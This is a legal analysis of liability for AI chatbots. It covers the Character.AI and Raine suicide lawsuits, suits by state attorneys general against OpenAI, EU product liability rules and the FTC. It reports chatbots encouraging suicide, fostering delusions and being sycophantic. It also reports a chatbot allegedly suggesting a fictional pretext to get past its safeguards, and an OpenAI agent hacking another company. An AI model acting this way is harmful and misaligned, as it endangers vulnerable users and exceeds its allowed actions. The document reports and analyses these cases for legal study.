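Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months in romantic and sexual role play with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court that October. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

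Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it. The same distinction protected the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia. It works well for a missing age check, which is a feature of the app whatever the characters say. Sycophancy is harder to classify because a developer builds it in through training, which seems like a design choice, but users encounter it only as words. Hilbert makes a similar point about chatbots that encourage suicide, where the speech is the harm and the law has no clear basis for separating it from the product.

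Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts have often dismissed suits that blame a death on a work of art. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), for instance, a California appeals court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech but, as Hilbert notes, she was not yet ready to treat the chatbot's words as speech. Her ruling left that question open, so citing it as a finding that chatbot output is not speech overstates it.

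Both sides have serious arguments. Hilbert draws on "speech certainty", the idea that words count as a person's speech only if that person knows what is being said. An engineer who trains a model can't know what it will write to a given user. The counterargument is that listeners have rights too, and a reader can value a text without knowing who, if anyone, meant it.

Even if a chatbot's output is speech, some of it may not be protected. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend, by phone and text message, to kill himself. A chatbot in a long private conversation is closer to Carter, who addressed one person whose state of mind she knew, than to Osbourne, whose song was the same for every listener. However, a chatbot has no intent for a prosecutor to prove.

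No higher court ruled on the question, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. Conway's order came from a trial court early in a case, so it does not bind other judges. By the time of the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

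### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. If a Facebook user libels someone, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create.

That exception is a serious problem for chatbot companies, because nobody else wrote the text the user sees. OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT responds to what the user types and reworks text that other people wrote. Character Technologies did not use Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case, though OpenAI later pleaded it against the Raines. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts had rejected the defence for chatbots by June 2026.

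Rulings in social media cases also help plaintiffs. Hilbert describes a California ruling by Judge Carolyn Kuhl that Section 230 covers a platform's decisions about what to publish but not its design decisions, such as weak age checks or features that maximise engagement. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court went further and treated the videos an algorithm recommends as the platform's own expression. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

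The two defences are difficult to combine, because a company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected speech weakens its claim that they are information provided by somebody else. The argument from listeners' rights avoids this problem, which may be why Character Technologies relied on it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations. Their claims include strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence and breach of California's unfair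 competition law. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI can argue that these messages show a safeguard working, while the Raines can reply that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation. Unusually for a product case, the transcripts record nearly everything that passed between the user and the product, but they can't show what Adam would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation or if he had never used one.

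The Raines also face an older obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's fault and the death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state that led to it. It is unsettled how far either exception covers the maker of a chatbot.

OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards, and Adam got past some safeguards by saying he was writing fiction. As with Tesla's inattentive drivers, the defence is weak if the maker should have foreseen the misuse, and teenagers often ignore terms of service. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the fictional pretext.

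On 6 November 2025 the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in California over GPT-4o. Four involve suicides, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits 4 involving suicides* (2025). In the other three, survivors say ChatGPT induced delusions that led to involuntary hospitalization, damaged careers or debt.

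The lawyers filed three of the seven suits in San Francisco and four in Los Angeles, so several judges might have had to decide the same questions. California avoids this by coordinating related cases before one judge. Many of the suits against OpenAI are now in Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The Tech Justice Law Project expects four more suits that it filed on 14 October 2026 to join them.

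Unlike a class action, coordination leaves each family with its own claim, and each must still prove what caused its loss. But the plaintiffs can share the cost of the expensive part, which is finding out how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and what its staff knew. Coordination suits a defect that has caused large and very different injuries, but it doesn't help users whose losses are too small to justify a suit.

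### Florida sues over the design

A state can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Kentucky was the first state to sue a chatbot company, filing against Character Technologies in early 2026 under consumer protection and privacy laws (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)). On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant.

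Florida brings ten counts. Four allege violations of the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, including one for collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The others are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, a claim for conduct that damages public health or safety.

Florida uses every available test on the design count. It argues that ordinary consumers do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. The safer-design argument is the least developed part of the complaint. Florida proposes a chatbot without "the harm-causing features", along with more safety testing and attention to OpenAI's own scientists. These proposals describe a result and a process,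 but no design that an engineer could build. A stronger argument would name a specific change, such as ending role play when a user mentions suicide, and show how much it would reduce the chatbot's usefulness.

The deception counts avoid much of this difficulty. The Florida Attorney General only has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. OpenAI told parents, for example, that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". A state suing over deceptive advertising also has no class to certify, whereas Tesla buyers lost their class action because they could not show that all of them had seen the same claim. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect misleading advertisements.

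Florida wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and court orders requiring warnings to users and parents' consent before young children's data is collected. The total penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and counting one violation for each of one million users would make the maximum $10 billion. Florida also reserved the right to seek punitive damages. Five weeks later, it joined the brief arguing that a $200 million punitive award against Tesla would discourage innovation.

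### Eight more states

Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's court. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found that large passages of the complaints are identical. Their central claim is that OpenAI told parents and other users that ChatGPT was safe when it knew otherwise. The states say ChatGPT encouraged suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice, and supported paranoid delusions. They also object to how OpenAI collects children's data.

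The suits also cover AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The states argue that such agents put the public at risk while OpenAI was advertising its safety testing.

The table draws on Bernard and Hendrix; Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026); Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026); and Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026). The sums come from Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

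| State | Law | Claim emphasised | Remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Consumer protection law | ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times to keep it from parents | Fines and changes to ChatGPT |
| Arkansas | Consumer protection law | Misleading statements about safety | Fines and changes to ChatGPT |
| Idaho | Consumer protection law | Reckless development, including rogue agents | $5,000 per violation; no testing of advanced models outside secure, independently verified environments; reports of incidents |
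| Iowa | Consumer Fraud Act | Inadequate warnings and limits for minors; a separate count on testing agents | Up to $40,000 per violation; repayment to consumers; deletion of residents' data; a halt to new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify the safeguards |
| Kansas | Consumer Protection Act | Harm to children and deception of parents | Compliance with state law and an end to the practices |
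| Montana | Consumer protection and privacy law | Misleading statements about safety; collection of personal data | Fines and changes to ChatGPT |
| Nebraska | Consumer Protection Act; Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act; Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | Deception about safety; weak age checks and parental controls | $50,000 per violation of the design code |
| West Virginia | Consumer protection laws | No age verification or guardrails on suicide and school shootings | Compliance with state law and an end to the practices |

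The attorneys general had practical reasons for suing separately. Brenna Bird of Iowa said state law lets her act for all Iowans who were hurt. That gives her much of what a class action offers, without having to win class certification or overcome arbitration clauses. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wants Nebraska parents on the jury. But nine state courts, counting Florida's, may now answer the same questions differently.

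Nebraska's design code claim is probably the most straightforward, because the legislature has already specified what a service for minors must do. Iowa and Idaho ask for much more. A court order that stops OpenAI from testing new models until outsiders approve its safeguards would amount to regulation in advance, and it would rest on statutes that legislators wrote to deal with dishonest sellers. Judges may punish false claims about safety testing but refuse to supervise the testing.

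*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that the group is far smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. The Meta litigation contributed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, in which Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children. A similar coalition may be forming against OpenAI. New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company in June on behalf of 42 states, asking about sycophancy, methods of keeping users engaged, and the treatment of minors (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI is cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

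### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has publicly told the states that it takes safety seriously and has already built protections that many other AI products lack. It added reminders to take a break in August 2025 and parental controls that September, a month after the Raines sued. It later added a tool that estimates a user's age. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the more protective version, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026. That August, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits on sexual content and talk of suicide.

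OpenAI has measured the results of some of these changes. In October 2025, along with its distress figures, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked difficult conversations for the test, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the test. Common Sense Media, an outside group, reported in October 2026 that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers.

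The changes may weaken the states' case for a court order about the current product because, as Fortune noted, all the incidents in their complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens. But the changes also suggest that a safer design was feasible, which could help the plaintiffs. Most American courts keep evidence of later improvements from the jury when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault, to avoid punishing companies for improving their products. California's supreme court has held that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict liability claims for defective products, so the families suing there may be able to use OpenAI's improvements against the company.

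### Where jurors put the blame

No jury has yet had to divide fault between a chatbot company and a dead user, but an experiment from November 2026 gives some idea of how jurors might do it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online and asked each to judge two of four short cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. In every case, someone had used an AI system and a victim had been harmed by accident.

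Participants first assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last round, participants learned how the law would convert their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed.

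In the first round, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI system. When they had to reassign that blame, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on which of several reasonable methods is used to calculate the shift. Learning the legal consequences rarely changed a verdict enough to affect compensation. The few participants who did change their verdicts gave a new reason about the facts and did not mention the money.

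A shift of this kind could be costly in a case like Raine, where the victim and the user are the same person. Suppose a juror first gives the company 45% of the fault, the user 35% and the chatbot 20%, and the loss is $1 million:

| Where the chatbot's 20% goes | Company | User | Award in California | Award in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the company | 65% | 35% | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| To the user | 45% | 55% | $450,000 | $0 |

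Florida's 2023 law bars the second claim because the user is more than half to blame, while California only reduces the award by the user's share of the blame.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole award, so that a victim could collect it from the company when the user has no money. That would help the target of a voice-cloning scam but do little for the Raines, because the victim's own share of the blame would still be deducted from the award first. The experiment has other limits as a guide to the chatbot suits. None of its cases involved suicide or a long relationship with a chatbot, and participants judged carelessness, not defective design. They also decided alone after reading a paragraph, while real jurors hear weeks of evidence and deliberate together.

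### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle several of these disputes by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Companies could not use their terms of service to waive liability, and states could keep stricter laws.

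The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product. The families now have little more than Conway's order to support their argument that it is. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover losses that product liability usually excludes. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and the bill could not override the First Amendment, so OpenAI would keep its two strongest defences.

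The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained in October 2026 that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and that the vast majority had not had a committee vote. He gave this as a reason for going to court.

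## The European Union's product liability law for software

American judges still disagree on whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone, in a car or on a distant server. A directive binds member states rather than companies, so each country has to write the rules into its own law. With a few exceptions, countries may not make these rules stricter or looser.

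The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which still appears in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive covers products launched before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union corrected the mistake in May 2026.

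Programs already on the market stay under the old law, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A major update may bring an old program under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantial modification like a new launch in some respects. Courts will have to decide which updates count as substantial.

The directive also covers free products supplied by a business, such as the free version of a chatbot. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for this exemption, because the commercial setting probably matters more than the price.

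### One bad update

Suppose that in February 2027 a company launches a health app that uses a language model to answer questions about medicines. In June an update stops the app from checking what else each user is taking. Over the next two weeks the app tells 50,000 people on blood thinners that they can safely take ibuprofen, although taking the two together can cause serious bleeding.

The company is liable as the manufacturer even if it tested the update carefully, because liability under the directive is strict. The developer of the language model is also liable if the model was a defective component that made the app defective. A business that sells somebody else's app under its own brand counts as a manufacturer too.

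If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured user can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A user who can't identify a responsible company in the EU can ask the seller to name one, and the seller becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. An app store can become liable in the same way, but only if it presents the app in a way that leads an average consumer to think the store provides it.

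Each liable company owes the user the full compensation and can then pursue the others for their shares. A company cannot reduce the award by blaming a third party. If Florida had this rule, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation in the *Benavides* case, rather than 33% of it. A court can still reduce the award, even to nothing, if the injured person was at fault. For example, a user whose doctor had warned against ibuprofen the week before might lose part of the compensation.

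The directive applies to those who make and supply products, but not to those who only use them. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is liable for mistakes in the letters under other rules, not as a manufacturer. The same should be true of an employer that screens job applicants with software bought from a vendor.

### Which losses count

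Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for three kinds of damage. The first is death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, which could cover the delusions alleged in some American chatbot lawsuits. The second is damage to property other than the defective product, unless the owner used the property exclusively for work. The third, new in this directive, is the destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

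Once a person has suffered one of these, the company must also pay for the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages after a stay in hospital. National law decides whether it must pay for pain and suffering. A person who has lost only money gets nothing under the directive. With invented but plausible figures, the bad update might have these results:

| Users affected | Loss for each | Total | Covered? |
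|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Internal bleeding, €12,000 in treatment and lost wages | €720,000 | Yes |
| 300 | Private health records wiped by the update, €50 to recover | €15,000 | Yes |
| 4,000 | Check-up that found nothing wrong, €40 | €160,000 | Probably not |
| All 50,000 | Subscription to the app, €30 | €1,500,000 | No |

Even if every injury claim succeeds, the directive covers €735,000 of a total loss of about €2.4 million. The claims for check-ups are the least certain to succeed. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a manufacturer may have to pay for an operation to replace a pacemaker that might fail. Users could argue that a check-up is also a cost of making them safe again, but their case is weaker because a blood test, unlike an operation, is hardly an injury in itself.

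Subscribers have rights under contract law. A separate 2019 EU directive on digital content entitles consumers to a repair, a price reduction or a refund if an app is not what the seller promised. That may recover the €30, but a user who lost savings by following a financial app's advice would need to claim damages under national law.

Sellers of AI agents can use this gap. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and points out that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. Article 15 stops a company from excluding its liability through its terms of service, but only for claims that the directive grants, so it has no effect on a clause about trading losses.

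Two other changes help claimants when harm is spread over many people. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, so the owner of a €300 phone ruined by a faulty update had no claim. The new directive removes that threshold. It also forbids countries to cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The old directive allowed such caps, and Germany's was €85 million. If a defect had caused 5,000 people injury losses of €50,000 each, or €250 million in all, each person would have received about a third of their loss under that cap.

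### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but what people are entitled to expect may be more or less than what they actually expect. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the instructions and the needs of the intended users. An app for people with heart disease therefore has to be safe for users who are likely to be on blood thinners.

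The directive also makes courts consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Courts judge a kettle by the safety people could expect on the day it went on sale, but they judge software that the manufacturer can still update by the safety people could expect when the manufacturer gave up control of it. For most apps, that doesn't happen while people are still using them.

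The June version is not defective merely because the company releases a fixed or improved model in July. But courts take account of a recall or other safety intervention, so withdrawing the update could count against the company.

In *Boston Scientific*, the Court held that a pacemaker can count as defective if it belongs to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, even without proof that the individual device is faulty. This reasoning fits AI systems whose answers vary. Even if the updated app gave some users on blood thinners the right advice, every copy had the same increased risk of giving dangerous advice.

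The company's best defense may be that its advice is information, not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the paper it was printed on. The new directive's preamble likewise excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book.

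An injured user can answer that the app was supposed to check a list of prescriptions and warn about dangerous combinations, not just display text, and that the update broke that function. This argument is strong if the app processes the user's own data, but weak if it shows everybody the same article by a pharmacist. A general chatbot falls somewhere in between, and the Court has not yet decided such a case.

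### What an injured user has to prove

A user who suffered bleeding must prove that the app was defective, that the bleeding happened, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. This is difficult because the company holds nearly all the evidence about the update.

The directive therefore gives both sides a right to evidence. A user who presents enough to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the advice and a hospital report, can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant material, which could include test results for the update, its version history and complaints from other users. The company, in turn, might ask for the user's medical records. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs have long had much broader rights to evidence, but in Germany, for example,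 parties to a lawsuit traditionally get few documents from each other.

Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it has a duty to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The second presumption could be the most useful one to a user making a claim over a health app. Software that gives patients individual advice about medicines is likely to be a medical device under EU law, which requires its manufacturer to assess risks and test for them. If the company released the update without doing this, the user does not have to explain what went wrong inside the program.

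Once the user has established the defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical for that defect. For example, bleeding is the typical result of taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner, while a heart attack would be harder to link to the advice.

Suppose that 20 of the 60 users who bled would have bled anyway, because blood thinners carry this risk on their own, and that nobody can tell which 20. The chance that the advice caused any one user's bleeding is then two in three. That would be enough for an American court, but a German judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact, which takes much more than a probability above 50%. All 60 might therefore lose in Germany without a presumption of causation, whereas with one each should win unless the company can show that the user's bleeding had another cause.

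If 40 of the 60 would have bled anyway, the company could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that each bleed probably had another cause. The directive lets defendants rebut every presumption but does not specify how strong their evidence must be. Depending on the national rule, the company could have to pay for all 60 injuries, although it caused only 20, or for none.

A further presumption covers cases that are too technical for the claimant to prove. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Courts may disagree about how much evidence is needed to show likelihood, and about when a difficulty is excessive. A company that has handed over 10,000 pages of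 test results, for example, can argue that the claimant now has everything needed.

### Defences and deadlines

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence would protect the maker of the health app, which was safe in February. The directive removes it for defects that arise from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The company is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, for example if researchers discover a new drug interaction in 2028 and the company leaves the old advice in place.

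The company may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is narrow, because the Court of Justice has held, under the 1985 directive, that the test is the most advanced knowledge available and not the usual practice in the industry. The danger of taking ibuprofen with blood thinners is in pharmacology textbooks, and a simple test would have revealed the fault, so the defence would be weak there. It is stronger where a system behaves in a way that no known test would have predicted. But developers know that language models make unpredictable mistakes, and courts may regard that tendency as the defect. Countries can abolish this defence for particular kinds of product.

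An injured person has three years to sue, from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Someone who connects the bleeding with the app only after a newspaper exposes the update in 2029 can still claim. The claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years.

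### Joining many small claims

The 60 people with serious injuries may find it worthwhile to sue alone, but nobody will sue alone over a €50 data loss. The directive on defective products lets an authorised body claim on behalf of several injured people. For consumers, the Representative Actions Directive of 2020 sets out the procedure, which EU countries have had to apply since June 2023.

Under that directive, an approved organisation such as a consumer association brings the case, whereas an American class action needs an affected person to lead it. The organisation can seek an injunction against an unlawful practice without showing that any consumer lost money. It can also seek redress, such as compensation, repairs or refunds. The laws it can enforce include product liability law and the rules on digital content, so one association could pursue the data losses and the subscription fees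 together.

Each country decides whether consumers must opt in by registering for the case or are included unless they opt out. The choice has a large effect on small claims. If all 50,000 users live in Germany, which uses opt-in, and 5% of them register for a €30 refund, the company pays €75,000. If they live in the Netherlands, which generally includes residents unless they opt out, it could owe nearly the whole €1.5 million. In Shavell's model, opt-in leaves *p*, the share of the harm that the company pays for, far below 1. Even in opt-out countries, consumers who live abroad have to opt in.

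Money is a further obstacle because consumer associations have small budgets and the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. Outside investors can fund lawsuits, but Germany's law on collective actions limits a funder's share to 10% of what the company has to pay. In a €75,000 case this is at most €7,500, which would not cover the expert witnesses. BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, still lists both these investors and the law among the new risks for manufacturers.

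The bleeding claims are also hard to combine because each user has a different medical history. German law allows a group claim for payment only if the individual claims are essentially similar. An association could instead ask the court to rule once on whether the update was defective, and each user would then have to prove their own injury and loss. This is closer to the coordination of the Californian suits against OpenAI than to a class action.

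### Germany on time, Austria late

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that day, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. It is the first full revision of German product liability law since 1989 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

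Austria had only a draft law. The justice ministry sent it to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. As of 4 December, Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website. The law is meant to take effect on 9 December, but legislators may have to decide whether it should apply to products launched before they pass it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, typically starts proceedings against countries that miss a directive's deadline by sending a letter of formal notice, which gives them two months to respond. It can then issue a reasoned opinion and take the country to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. These proceedings do not compensate injured people. A directive creates no direct claim against a private company, so an Austrian user hurt before the new law applies would have to rely on the existing Austrian act of 1988. Judges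 must interpret that act in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. If this fails, the user can sue the Austrian state for the loss its delay caused, but this is difficult for anyone without a large claim.

### What the AI Act offers injured people

The EU's better-known AI law, the AI Act of 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets safety requirements for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, and regulates the developers of general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said the Commission had since asked several developers about their safety practices.

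The AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the money goes to public budgets. People can complain to a regulator, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, has also criticized its lack of a right to compensation (reported in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

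Still, the Act can help a victim indirectly. A breach of one of its safety requirements could trigger the presumption that a product was defective, provided the requirement was meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered. Amendments in 2026, known as the AI omnibus, delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, so this help will come later than planned. Consumer associations can bring representative actions over breaches of the Act, but they can win compensation only if another law provides a right to it. The EU's data protection regulation provides such a right, including for distress, if a company has broken its rules on personal data.

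### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the new product liability rules. It was meant for claims based on fault, which the product rules do not cover. Victims, including companies, could have brought such claims against the user of an AI system as well as its developer, for any kind of loss that national law compensates.

The proposal had two main parts. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a breach of duty if they refused. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. For example, a screening program might reject a job applicant after its developer trained it on badly unbalanced data. The applicant would have had to prove that the developer breached its duty, that the breach was reasonably likely to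 have influenced the program's score, and that the score led to the loss. The court would then have presumed that the breach produced the score.

This would have helped some victims of discrimination, though less than supporters sometimes imply, because EU equality law already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant has shown facts that suggest it. But applicants have difficulty getting those facts. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired somebody else, although a court could take the employer's silence into account. The proposed disclosure rule would have helped applicants get this kind of evidence.

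It would have done less for people who lost only money, because it left national law to decide which losses to compensate. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by fault, but German negligence law mostly does not, so a presumption of causation would often not have helped such claimants in Germany.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a different reason when the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. He said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

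The debate split the centrist parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger, whom nobody hesitates to hold liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and that European developers are falling behind their American and Chinese competitors. The centre-right is itself divided. The German conservative Axel Voss wants liability requirements as part of an international inspection system, and Jahangir's interview with Uuk lists him among the members who see gaps in the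 law.

Van Sparrentak's comparison understates existing protection, because the new product liability rules already treat an AI system that injures someone much like an exploding charger. Kokalari's reply overstates it, because the AI Act punishes companies without compensating anyone. The gaps are in protection against financial loss, discrimination and harm done before a product is on sale. Hugging Face, for example, can't use the product liability directive over the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because it is a company. Even an injured person's claim might fail if the agents were still in testing, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service.

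The withdrawn directive would have only partly filled these gaps. Hugging Face could have relied on the directive's presumption of causation, but would still have had to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The European Parliament cannot propose legislation, so any new directive would have to come from the Commission. Síkela defended the Commission's decision to withdraw the old one.

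## The US Federal Trade Commission: Rite Aid and false claims for AI products

The new European product liability rules do not cover people who have lost only money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act for such people without waiting for them to sue. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair business practices.

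A practice is deceptive if a company's claim, or its silence, is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) pointed out in comments to the agency. Tesla's buyers lost their class action because it was difficult to prove who had seen a claim, but that difficulty would not stop the FTC.

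An unfair practice need not involve a lie. It has to meet three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

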